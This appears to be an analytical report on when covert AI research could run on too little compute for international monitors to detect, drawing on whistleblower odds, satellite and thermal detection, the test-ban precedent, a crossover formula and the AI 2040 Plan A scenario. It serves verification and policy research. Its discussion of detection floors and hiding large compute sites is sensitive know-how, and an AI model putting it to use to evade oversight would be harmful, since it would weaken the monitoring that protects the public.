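Insiders can expose a site that looks ordinary from outside. Baker and colleagues argue that whistleblower programmes could work even if a covert project splits its chips among fairly small clusters. Splitting the hardware does not reduce the number of researchers, managers and technicians who know about the project.

An invented example shows how much the number of people matters. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 1% chance each year of telling a foreign government or inspectorate, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people does so within t years is

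1 − 0.99ⁿᵗ

If each person independently had a 1% chance per year of revealing the project, the chance that at least one of 100 people would reveal it would be 63% in one year and 95% in three. With ten people, it would be 10% in one year and 26% in three. The 1% is arbitrary, and real decisions aren't independent, because a government would choose loyal staff and could punish their families. But the example shows why Koopmanschap and Barten expect this evidence to weaken at smaller sites, which employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

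Whether human sources can reveal a covert project depends more on its headcount than on its power use. Automation could therefore raise the detection floor, the size below which a project goes unnoticed, because a project needs fewer people who might talk if AI systems do most of the research. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cites statements by the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028. Most forecasts of when covert research could escape detection model the fall in compute but not the fall in staff.

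*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that human intelligence will become more important. It expects AI to make technical surveillance cheap while flooding analysts with noise and disinformation, which would make a trusted person's account more valuable. It also notes that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where intelligence officers will operate, so human sources may become harder to run.

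A tip is also most useful alongside other evidence. It narrows a million candidate buildings to a handful, so the false-positive rate hardly matters. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest combining satellite images with inspections of suspect sites, and checking suppliers' records for further leads. Data centres need many specialised components besides chips, and suppliers may know where those components went.

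### Concealment and classified methods

All the tests and maps above concern sites that nobody was hiding. Concealment raises the minimum size at which a site can be detected, but no public study measures by how much. Koopmanschap and Barten give a range of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e for hidden sites, but they call it very uncertain and consider a site at the upper end difficult to hide.

Intelligence agencies may be much better than open researchers at detecting covert sites. They have better sensors, intercepted communications and informants, which they can combine. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort. Some agencies may already be able to detect sites well below 10 MW.

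In August 2026, the Institute for Progress recommended that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign AI compute without the other side's cooperation, much as they track nuclear material. The recommendation suggests that the institute believed the agencies could not yet do this, though it may not know what they can do.

Some of these unknowns could raise the detection floor and others could lower it, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out, so a forecast should try several floors. For unconcealed sites, Clymer's data are consistent with a floor anywhere from about 2,500 to 10,000 H100e, if monitors can handle the false leads. For concealed sites, the floor could be 100,000 H100e for open research and is unknown for an intelligence agency.

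The floor also depends on what chance of detection, over what period, counts as "reliably" finding a site. If monitors had a 20% chance of finding a given site each year, and each year's search were independent, they would have a 67% chance of finding it within five years. Such monitoring would offer poor protection against a project that needs six months, but it might still deter a government planning a programme of several years if the consequences of discovery were severe.

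### Whether better monitoring can lower the floor

Thermal imaging is the most frequently proposed improvement. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called it particularly promising because computing hardware gives off so much heat. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, and think monitors could begin using the method within a year. They think ordinary satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and may not distinguish either from industrial buildings.

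Commercial thermal imaging from space is improving. In December 2025, SatVu (2025), a company that sells such images, published an image of a bitcoin miner's data centre in Texas with a resolution of 3.5 metres. It launched another satellite with the same resolution in March 2026. At that resolution, a building of 2,000 square metres covers about 160 pixels, while the 12-metre container that can hold 100 H100e covers two or three. The Texas site is one of the largest data centres in the United States, so the image is weak evidence of how well the technology would work near 10 MW. The image also can't show whether the computers are mining bitcoin or doing AI research, because heat reveals how much power a building uses but not what its computers are doing.

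Regular satellite imaging could catch a site during construction, when it is most conspicuous. The Federation of American Scientists found satellite images better suited to tracking construction than to monitoring finished buildings. Land clearing, foundations and the installation of cooling equipment all leave visible changes, and foundations can even reveal the planned layout of the racks. Images start at roughly $15 per square kilometre, so one pass over the area covered by the Delhi tiles would cost about $11,000 at that price, and states could afford many passes. But repeated imaging would help mainly with large sites built after monitoring starts, because a small cluster in an existing building requires little construction.

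Cooperation from the inspected country could reduce the smallest detectable amount of compute more than new sensors could. Baker and colleagues propose adapting an International Atomic Energy Agency practice in which inspectors check a facility's design for features that don't match its declared purpose. For AI, inspectors would look for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips. Seismic and acoustic sensors can help confirm a suspicion, including about underground sites, but monitors have to place them nearby. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore don't regard them as a way to search for sites.

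Little of this work has been done. The Institute for Progress estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, and most of the technologies it lists concern declared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether small sites are poorly detected because of a lack of effort or a fundamental limit. For a site of 100 H100e, the limit looks fundamental for any method that relies only on observing the outside of a building. Detection has more room to improve between 1,000 and 10,000 H100e, which is also the range where Clymer's test has the least data.

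### The test-ban precedent

Negotiators faced a similar problem over nuclear tests. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year as part of a complete test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to check the doubtful cases. Each figure reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept and how much spying it feared, rather than a technical calculation. The treaty signed later that year was only a partial ban and did not prohibit underground tests.

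In the nuclear test-ban debate, earthquakes produced false leads, as innocent buildings would in a search for covert AI research, and inspectors could check only a few. At seven inspections a year, checking 10,000 false leads would take more than 1,400 years. Any AI agreement with so few inspections would need either a detector that produced extremely few false leads or very good tips.

Negotiators facing a high detection floor could also follow the 1963 treaty and prohibit only what monitors can detect. For AI, a limit enforced by satellites alone would have to be very loose. A site just under 10 MW, with 7,700 H100s, could complete about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations in a year at the working speed used earlier. That is 240 times the training limit in MIRI's draft agreement, so the agreement has to rely mostly on its other tools, such as inspections and whistleblowers.

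Daley warns that better monitoring can make agreement harder. The data that expose a violation may also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power or which sites do military work. Governments then restrict access, which leaves more uncertainty, and domestic opponents cite that uncertainty to demand stricter checks. During the test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but its practical value depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it. The same dispute could arise over concealed computing sites, because nobody has measured how well concealment works.

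The analogy fails over time because AI methods improve. A limit that is adequate when governments sign an agreement can become inadequate even if monitoring does not get worse. Daley notes that a training run could then comply with the limit and still produce the capability the limit was meant to prevent.

An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later built into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley argues that two decades is too long for AI, and proposes short, repeated exercises that could start unofficially, before governments harden their positions. The exercises would measure what each system can detect, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. A cheap first exercise would be a blind search of a region where the organisers already know every data centre, which would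 produce the false-positive rate that the 10 MW figure lacks.

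## A worked projection and how much its answer moves

In this example, a covert effort needs 100,000 H100e today, which draw 130 MW at the working figure of 1.3 kW per chip, and monitors reliably find any site above 10 MW. The power requirement has to fall by a factor of 13 before the effort can hide in one building. A short formula converts that factor into a length of time.

### The formula

Call the requirement P and the detection floor F, both in megawatts. Each year, better methods divide the requirement by a factor a, and more efficient chips divide it by e. If the target is relative, the requirement also grows by a factor g as the best known AI improves. Better monitoring may shrink the smallest detectable site by a factor d. After t years:

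requirement = P × gᵗ ÷ (a × e)ᵗ

floor = F ÷ dᵗ

The effort reaches the floor when the two are equal. Taking logarithms and solving for t gives:

t = ln(P/F) ÷ (ln a + ln e − ln g − ln d)

The numerator is the size of the gap, and the denominator is the speed at which it closes. If the denominator is zero, the gap never changes, and if it is negative, the gap widens. In either case, the crossover never happens. A factor of 1 has no effect, because ln 1 is 0.

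With P = 130 and F = 10, the numerator is ln 13, or 2.56. If methods improve 3× a year and nothing else changes, the denominator is ln 3, or 1.10, and the crossover comes after 2.3 years. The cases below are illustrations, not forecasts. Any factor not listed in a case is set to 1.

| Requirement | Factors | Time to crossover | What the case represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 MW | a = 3, e = 1.6 | 1.6 years | New chips keep reaching the hidden site |
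| 130 MW | a = 3 | 2.3 years | The site has only old chips |
| 130 MW | a = 60 | 0.6 years | Scher's headline rate continues |
| 130 MW | a = 1.3 | 9.8 years | Progress is slower than even Patel and Han's 1.57× |
| 130 MW | a = 3, d = 2 | 6.3 years | Monitors halve the floor every year |
| 130 MW | a = 3, g = 3 | Never | The target rises as fast as methods improve |
| 1,300 MW | a = 3 | 4.4 years | The effort starts ten times larger |

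The projection assumes that energy efficiency improves 1.6× a year, but computation per watt has improved only 1.3× to 1.4× a year. At 1.4×, the first case takes 1.8 years.

The crossover date depends on the logarithm of the requirement, so a tenfold error in P moves it by only 2.1 years when a is 3. Errors in the rate matter more, especially when progress is slow. Halving the rate from 3× to 1.5× delays the crossover by four years, but halving it from 60× to 30× delays it by less than two months.

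The formula is least reliable when the terms in the denominator nearly cancel. With a = 3, it gives 76 years if d = 2.9 and an infinite time if d = 3, and nobody can measure either rate precisely enough to distinguish those cases.

### Adding the chips

A site small enough to hide also needs chips to fill it. Let N be the requirement in H100e, S the untracked stock, and f the share of that stock lost each year. The stock is large enough after

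t = ln(N/S) ÷ (ln a + ln(1 − f) − ln g)

The calculation leaves out energy efficiency because H100e measure computing power, not electricity. If the requirement starts at 100,000 H100e and falls by a factor of three each year (a = 3), while the untracked stock starts at 10,000 and shrinks by 10% a year, the two are equal after 2.3 years, at about 7,800 H100e.

The crossover comes at the later of the two dates, which coincide here. But 10,000 H100e is the low end of Scher's guess at how many would escape monitoring. If a million are missing, the covert effort could have enough chips from the start, and the crossover date would depend only on when it could be concealed.

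Besides losing chips to failures, the hidden stock could shrink because monitors keep finding them. If monitors removed half of the remaining chips every year, the stock of 10,000 would not become sufficient until 5.7 years had passed. Continuing to search after the agreement starts could thus delay a crossover by years, but only if the initial count was very good.

### What makes a target fixed or relative

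The case with g = 3 has no crossover, so the choice of target can matter more than any measurement. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown analyse the underlying effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, using a curve of a model's performance against the money spent on training it. When methods or chips improve, the curve shifts sideways for the access effect (the same performance costs less) and upwards for the performance effect (the same money buys better performance).

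Their example of the access effect is an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better methods and hardware together cut the cost by a factor of about 3.8 a year. For a fixed target, only the access effect matters, and g is 1.

For a relative target, the leader's gains count too. Suppose the leader's hardware grows by a factor c each year and everyone shares the same methods. The leader's effective compute, meaning its hardware multiplied by the quality of its methods, then grows by a × c, which is the value of g. Putting this into the formula removes a altogether:

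t = ln(P/F) ÷ (ln e − ln c − ln d)

So better methods don't help a covert group keep pace with a leader who also has them. If the leader's hardware stops growing, the crossover takes 7.6 years if the covert group can still get chips that improve 1.4× a year, and never happens if it can only use old chips. Without an agreement, the leader's hardware keeps growing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for a single site doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3× a year, so the compute needed to keep pace would rise.

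Pilz, Heim and Brown's basic model assumes that everyone gets each improvement at the same time. They doubt this, because leading developers publish less than they used to. OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. A covert group that learns of new methods late falls further behind a relative target and approaches a fixed one more slowly.

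Performance ceilings, by contrast, help others catch up with the leader. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute gains the leader almost nothing. A treaty that successfully halts the leader also lets others catch up, which makes possible a crossover that continued competition might have prevented.

The right target for a given danger depends partly on whether a stronger model can defend against a weaker one. In algorithmic trading, a slight lead can win most of the profit, so the relevant measure is distance from the leader. Defence against biological attack may be different, because Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that even a very capable protein model may not find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker model designed. Where a lead offers so little protection, the fixed target is the right one.

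The access effect also weakens training limits even when monitors enforce them perfectly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives this as a reason to lower such limits over time. To block the same capability at a = 3, MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² after three years. After 4.2 years it would reach 10²², where supervision begins in the draft. The paper also gives reasons to raise limits, such as evidence that the models above them pose little risk. It adds that as training gets cheaper, the rules cover smaller organisations, which makes oversight more expensive.

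### When the rate itself changes

The formula assumes constant rates. If they change, the crossover still comes once the gap has closed thirteenfold in total. If progress starts at 3× a year and its logarithmic rate doubles every year, the crossover comes after 1.4 years instead of 2.3. If the rate halves every year from the same start, the total reduction never exceeds 4.9×, so the requirement levels off at about 27 MW and stays above the floor.

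A trend fitted to one period can be badly wrong about the next. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on a combined index of benchmarks began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. The index reflects growing compute as well as better methods, so it doesn't show that *a* rose by that much.

The most direct recent evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that, on well-defined tasks, Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Estimates range from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on the analysis, and the figure falls to 1.4× when METR includes models from other laboratories.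 METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and sees no obvious bottleneck in the next year.

If a doubled pace also applies to compute efficiency, the time to crossover falls from 2.3 years to 1.2. The full range of METR's estimates would put that time between 0.8 and 2.1 years. This conversion is loose because METR measured what models can do, not how much compute they need. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

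Other company data are consistent with this but measure research progress less directly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every human workday. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that an AI model let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

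Staff who produce four times as much don't make progress four times as fast, and there is little agreement on how much faster progress gets. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that speeding up researchers fivefold would double the overall pace of progress. Anthropic thought a doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extrapolates to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls the extrapolation naive.

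### Whether scarce compute would hold research back

AI agents can write code and propose experiments, but the experiments still need chips to run on. If research needs labor and compute in fairly fixed proportions, a large number of automated researchers would soon run out of compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave too little weight to this constraint. A company whose researchers became faster would also buy more compute for their experiments. Once Tadepalli counts that growth in compute, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below half.

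The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. If it is above 1, more labour can make up for a lack of compute, but if it is below 1, compute sets a ceiling on progress. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They looked at how much the companies shifted from staff to compute as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

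The two estimates gave opposite answers. With total research compute as the input, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. With the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs as the input instead, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

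We can't tell from the data which of these answers is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is doubtful even for OpenAI, the company it came from, because Epoch AI estimates that final training runs made up only a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute.

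Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tests the idea by estimating how fast progress could get with unlimited researchers and no extra chips. An elasticity of 0.7, which economists have estimated for American manufacturing, implies a ceiling of about six times today's speed. Other estimates from the wider economy imply ceilings between 2 and 100 times today's speed. Forethought finds a ceiling below 10 times implausible, because abundant researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and learn more from small ones.

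It also points out that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet progress has not slowed. This is a good argument against the most pessimistic reading of Whitfill and Wu, but it doesn't show that a group with a small fraction of the leaders' compute could do as well.

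Anson Ho, reviewing the literature for Epoch AI, leans towards thinking that bottlenecks are strong, for a different reason. If most past gains came from a few techniques that help only in large runs, researchers cannot repeat those gains without large runs. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, treats this as the central disagreement in the debate. Ho leaves open whether improvements in training data also depend on scale.

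Much of this argument is about a far larger gain than a crossover requires. Forethought defines a software intelligence explosion as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year on existing hardware, and gives it a 10% to 40% chance. The covert effort in this projection needs a thirteenfold gain, so a bottleneck that appears only after several powers of ten would not prevent it. Even with the sixfold ceiling on research speed taken from manufacturing, a crossover could come in under five months if research reached that speed at once.

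Scarce compute is a more serious obstacle for a covert group that has to make its own discoveries. Tadepalli uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A group with the same labour as a leading laboratory but a tenth of its compute would progress about 35% as fast. If the laboratory's pace were 3× a year, the group would take 6.6 years to achieve a thirteenfold reduction. To match the laboratory's pace, it would need 6.6 times as much labour. AI agents could supply that labour, but they also run on chips, so each chip the group assigns to them is one fewer for experiments.

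### How far restrictions on research would slow the trend

A ban on efficiency research, like the one in MIRI's draft, would multiply the time to crossover by 1 ÷ (1 − s), where s is the share of progress it prevents, measured in logarithms. Preventing half of progress would lengthen that time from 2.3 years to 4.7, and preventing 90% would lengthen it to 23 years. At a rate of 60× a year, crossover would still come in 15 months even if the ban prevented half of progress. Barnett concludes from the published range of rates that governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months.

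Nobody has tried this, so there is no measured value for s. A rough idea comes from asking what research effort produced the past trend. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4× a year, or 0.86 log points, and models efficiency as depending on all the research done so far. If effort stops growing, that total rises in a straight line instead of exponentially. Adapting the model to this case gives:

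reduction after t years = (1 + 0.86 × m × t)^(ln a ÷ 0.86)

Here m is the research effort that continues, as a share of the effort when the agreement began.

| Earlier rate | Past growth in effort continues | Effort stays constant (m = 1) | Effort falls to a tenth (m = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 2.3 years | 7.5 years | 75 years |
| 10× a year | 1.1 years | 1.9 years | 19 years |

On these figures, ending the growth of research effort would more than triple the time to crossover at the lower rate. The effect is probably smaller, because the equation assumes that researchers never duplicate each other's work. If a hundred times as many researchers made only ten times as much progress, the figures in the top row would be 2.3, 4.0 and about 13 years. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute for experiments, so it is a weak guide to training.

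The calculation treats research effort as human effort. Under an agreement, inspectors might be able to identify most of the people who can advance the frontier and interview them regularly about their work. Barnett thinks there are relatively few such people and that a government would struggle to recruit them secretly. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and states may deny inspectors access to classified programmes. If AI systems can do the research, monitoring people would achieve much less. Barnett also classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, so a restriction can only preserve the gap that exists when it starts.

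A narrow restriction may just redirect research. In August 2026, OpenAI imposed extra security rules on its Astra models. Over the following week, compute for experiments on those models fell by 59%, while compute for experiments on other models rose by 17%. OpenAI calculates that this increase offset about 85% of the drop. These figures cover one company for one week, and they measure chip use, not discoveries. Still, a treaty that banned only certain kinds of efficiency research would probably shift some of that effort to other research.

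Restrictions strong enough to prevent runaway progress could be far too weak to prevent a crossover. In Tadepalli's model, efficiency is the most likely constraint on a self-sustaining acceleration, and at the central estimate, cutting the efficiency gained from research by about 6% would rule it out. The same cut lowers the covert effort's yearly factor from 2.5× to 2.4× and delays the crossover from 2.8 years to 3.0.

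### What one discovery could do

A single discovery that cuts the requirement by a factor k brings the crossover forward by ln k ÷ ln a years, if nothing else is changing. At a = 3, a fivefold saving brings it forward by 1.5 years and a tenfold saving by 2.1 years. A saving of more than thirteenfold would put the effort below the floor at once, leaving monitors no time to improve their methods.

Savings of this size have precedents. One 2023 estimate, which Ho collected for Epoch AI, found that a single post-training technique usually improved a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30. Those figures come from rough calculations, and a technique that helps a large model may do little for the small one that a covert group can train. Ho suggests that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2.

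Past trends already include discoveries like these, so a forecaster who adds them to the usual rate counts them twice. But a smooth trend leaves out the uncertainty about timing. Anthropic describes most progress as incremental, with paradigm-shifting ideas arriving years apart. As an extreme case, suppose all progress came from tenfold discoveries at random times, frequent enough to average 3× a year. One discovery would take the effort from 130 MW to 13 MW, just above the floor, so it would need two to get below it. The chance of both arriving within a year would be 8%, and the chance of still not having both after five years would be 31%.

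Governments can tighten the rules in response to a public discovery, although every covert group can also use it. If a covert group makes the discovery in secret, monitors will keep enforcing limits that no longer work.

### Which inputs move the date most

The table changes one input at a time from the 2.3-year case and lists the inputs roughly in order of how much they move the date. The last two rows apply to the chip condition, with a requirement of 100,000 H100e.

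| Input | Range tried | Time to crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Fixed (g = 1) to relative (g = 3) | 2.3 years to never |
| Algorithmic progress | 60× to 1.57× a year | 0.6 to 5.7 years |
| Starting requirement | 1.3 to 1,300 MW | Already past to 4.4 years |
| Yearly fall in the floor | None to 2× | 2.3 to 6.3 years |
| Present floor | 130 to 3.2 MW | Now to 3.4 years |
| Energy efficiency | 1.4× a year to none | 1.8 to 2.3 years |
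| Untracked stock, losing 10% a year | 1 million to 10,000 H100e | Already met to 2.3 years |
| Losses from a stock of 10,000 H100e | 5% to 20% a year | 2.2 to 2.6 years |

The order depends on ranges that are not equally well supported. Published estimates support the range for algorithmic progress, but a floor that halves every year is only an assumption, since no public record shows the floor falling at all. The range for the starting requirement is wide because it covers projects as different as improving one method and matching a leading company.

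Tadepalli ranked inputs more formally for a related question, whether AI progress will become self-sustaining. In 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would have removed 45% of the uncertainty, while knowing the other five inputs together would have removed 24%. This supports ranking algorithmic progress high here, although the simulations did not include a detection floor or hidden chips.

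The effect of the starting requirement and the detection floor also depends on how fast the requirement falls. If it falls by a factor of 60 a year, a tenfold change in either one moves the date by less than seven months, so better satellites and better case records would hardly matter. If it falls by a factor of 1.3 a year, the same change moves the date by almost nine years. Work on detection therefore delays the date most when research is slow.

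## Published forecasts and scenarios

Almost nobody has published a date for when covert AI research could run on too little compute to be detected. People who write about hidden AI projects usually estimate related quantities, such as how long a project that had already escaped detection would need to become dangerous, or how large training runs must be for monitors to find them.

The most detailed attempt is *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than humans in every way, and nobody builds it until 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), who released the scenario in July, say that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They recommend the deal, which they call Plan A, but do not predict it. Rodriguez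 and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the authors give something like it a 5% to 20% chance. The authors do intend their account of what would follow the deal, including hidden projects, as a prediction.

### How much computing power a cheat could keep

Under Plan A, the United States and China each move their AI chips into data centres that the other can audit. A supplement, *Covert AI Projects*, estimates that China could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This estimate assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carries out its side competently.

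In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. The central figure is about 1.5 million, without accounting for later detection. In the branch that follows a Chinese covert project, the project has about 500,000 H100e, which is also the upper end of Scher's guess at how many would escape monitoring.

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, puts the hidden share at 1.5% in his blog post *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). This is just above the top of the supplement's interval, so it is better read as a cautious assumption than a central estimate.

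Past smuggling suggests that even 1.5%, the top of the supplement's range, could be too low. Epoch AI's 90% interval for chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 is equivalent to about 1.5% to 8% of the world's AI computing power. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because smugglers had three years and faced weak enforcement, while Plan A assumes intrusive inspections. The smuggled share will also shrink if smuggling grows more slowly than chip production. Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e would be only 0.3% of a world total of 200 million in 2029. But if the smuggled share stayed at 3%, smugglers would have 6 million H100e by then, twelve times what the scenario's covert project has.

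A project with 500,000 H100e would also be hard to hide in one place. Built from H100s, it would draw 650 MW. Even with chips three years more advanced, it would draw about 240 to 300 MW, far above the 10 MW at which satellite searches start to fail. According to an essay by Algorism, the scenario puts the Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam, which would supply power without long transmission lines or fuel deliveries. One of the scenario's authors thinks monitors would very likely find the project anyway. *AI 2040* therefore explores how much damage the project could do if monitors missed it, without forecasting that they would.

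### Why one year of work might take ten

Alexander reports an estimate of "somewhere north of a decade" before the hidden project could reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. Alexander expects computing power to become untrackable later than that. Once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, Alexander argues, agreements between rivals who distrust each other stop working, which is why Alexander wants the plan finished "before a few decades are up."

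Readers questioned the first figure, asking why a covert project would need more than ten years to do one year's work, since the deal stops the race about a year before superintelligence. An author replied that the project has far less compute, about 500,000 H100e, while roughly half of the world's 200 million H100e goes to AI research and development.

The equation from Ryan Greenblatt used earlier, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, offers a rough check. Suppose the hidden group has as much labour as the open programme, which uses 100 million H100e, and gets no help from outside:

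| Hidden compute (H100e) | Share of 200 million | Time to do one year of the open programme's work |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 16 years |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 11 years |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 6.6 years |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 5.0 years |
| 6 million | 3% | 3.5 years |

The scenario's figure of 500,000 gives 11 years, so "north of a decade" is reasonable for that case. It does not hold across the whole range, because the central estimate of 1.5 million gives under seven years and the top of the interval gives five.

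The check leaves out several factors. No single company controls all 100 million H100e, and if the hidden group is compared with a leader that has a quarter of them, the 11 years become about six. Published research would also help the hidden group. On the other hand, if AI systems do the research, labour depends on chips too, and progress becomes proportional to compute. A group with a two-hundredth of the compute, working alone, would then need 200 years to do one year's work. The result depends more on where the group's researchers and ideas come from than on how many chips it hides.

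Alexander's longer limit of "a few decades" is plausible only if governments have already found a way to hold research back. If training a dangerous AI takes 100,000 H100e now and "academic-grade" means 100, the compute requirement has to fall a thousandfold to reach academic-grade. If it falls 3× a year, that takes 6.3 years. For it to take 30 years, the requirement could fall by only 1.26× a year, which is slower than any published estimate of past progress.

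### Slower algorithms and more chips

Plan A lets lawful computing power keep growing but slows the improvement of algorithms, because a hidden project can copy better algorithms but not chips. If lawful computing power doubled every year for five years and the hidden stock stayed at 500,000 H100e, the hidden share would fall from 0.25% to less than 0.01%.

This works well against a target defined relative to what others can do, but much less well against a fixed one, such as designing a biological weapon, which does not get harder when other people have more chips.

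The plan also makes all AI research public, which seems to give the hidden project access to every discovery. In the online discussion of the announcement, the AI Futures Project defended this by arguing that companies will spend less on discoveries they can't keep to themselves. A commenter objected that freedom to publish attracts good researchers, and reported that Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's authors, had found this argument compelling in a podcast interview. Dean accepted that transparency alone would not be enough and that regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

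Another commenter doubted that regulators could act in time. They imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training dataset, after which its model becomes subtly better. American regulators open talks with their Indian counterparts, but European and American companies copy the method before the talks produce results. The commenter thought this kind of regulation would slow progress by a factor of two at most, which would only double the time to crossover.

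Tom Davidson, a researcher on intelligence explosions, calls the growing stock of lawful chips "dry tinder" because governments could turn all of it to capabilities research at once if the deal collapsed. To reduce this risk, the plan would put new data centres where the rival power could destroy them. This deters a sudden breakout as long as both sides believe the threat, but the rival cannot threaten a covert site that nobody has found.

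### Restricting chips instead

Some participants in the discussion wanted to reverse the plan's priorities. A staff member of Lightcone, which runs the forum where the discussion took place, proposed letting algorithms improve while heavily restricting the supply of chips. Scarce compute would slow research by itself, and the staff member thought this would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

Nobody in the discussion derived that number, and it refers to the arrival of superintelligence, not to detection. The earlier worked example still shows roughly what it would require. For a 130 MW effort to stay above a 10 MW floor for 15 years, the compute requirement could fall by no more than 1.19× a year. Under Greenblatt's equation, slowing progress from 3× to 1.19× a year would take a sixtyfold cut in research compute, with labour unchanged. Governments would have to switch off or destroy most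 existing chips, not just freeze the supply of new ones.

A different commenter proposed destroying a large share of the chips, the factories and the most advanced lithography machines, and dispersing the teams that know how to build them. The commenter estimated that if the agreement later failed, rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years. The commenter argued that governments are much better at controlling large machines than at controlling ideas.

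One author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but saw a weakness. A hidden project with 100,000 GPUs could lead everyone in a world without computers, but would gain little advantage in a world full of lawful AI. The author imagined it making "an OOM or two" (10 to 100 times) of algorithmic progress between 2030 and 2040 and coming within a few years of automating AI research. That is a gain of 1.26× to 1.58× a year, about as slow as the slowest published estimates. At 3× a year, the project would gain a factor of 100 in a little over four years.

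At such slow rates of improvement, chip failure could determine whether a hidden project gains or loses ground once nobody is making chips. The commenter believed that most GPUs break after about five years of use. If four-fifths failed in that time, the project's stock would shrink by 28% a year. A project whose methods improved 1.26× a year would then lose ground, while one at 1.58× would still gain.

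### Whether spies would find it

The same commenter was less worried about covert projects than the authors were, and estimated an over 70% chance that espionage would expose one. The commenter thought that governments that had just blown up their own chip factories would then probably bomb the site, and expected both powers to foresee this and not attempt a covert project.

The 70% estimate is a personal judgement with no time limit. Under the earlier assumption that each insider has a 1% chance per year of talking, a project reaches a 70% chance of exposure after about 120 person-years, such as 12 people working for ten years. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips would need far more than 12 people. If the chance per person is only 0.1%, because the state picks loyal staff and watches them, reaching 70% takes about 1,200 person-years, or 12 years for a project with 100 staff. The estimate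 is therefore believable for a large project that lasts a decade, but much less believable for a small, automated one.

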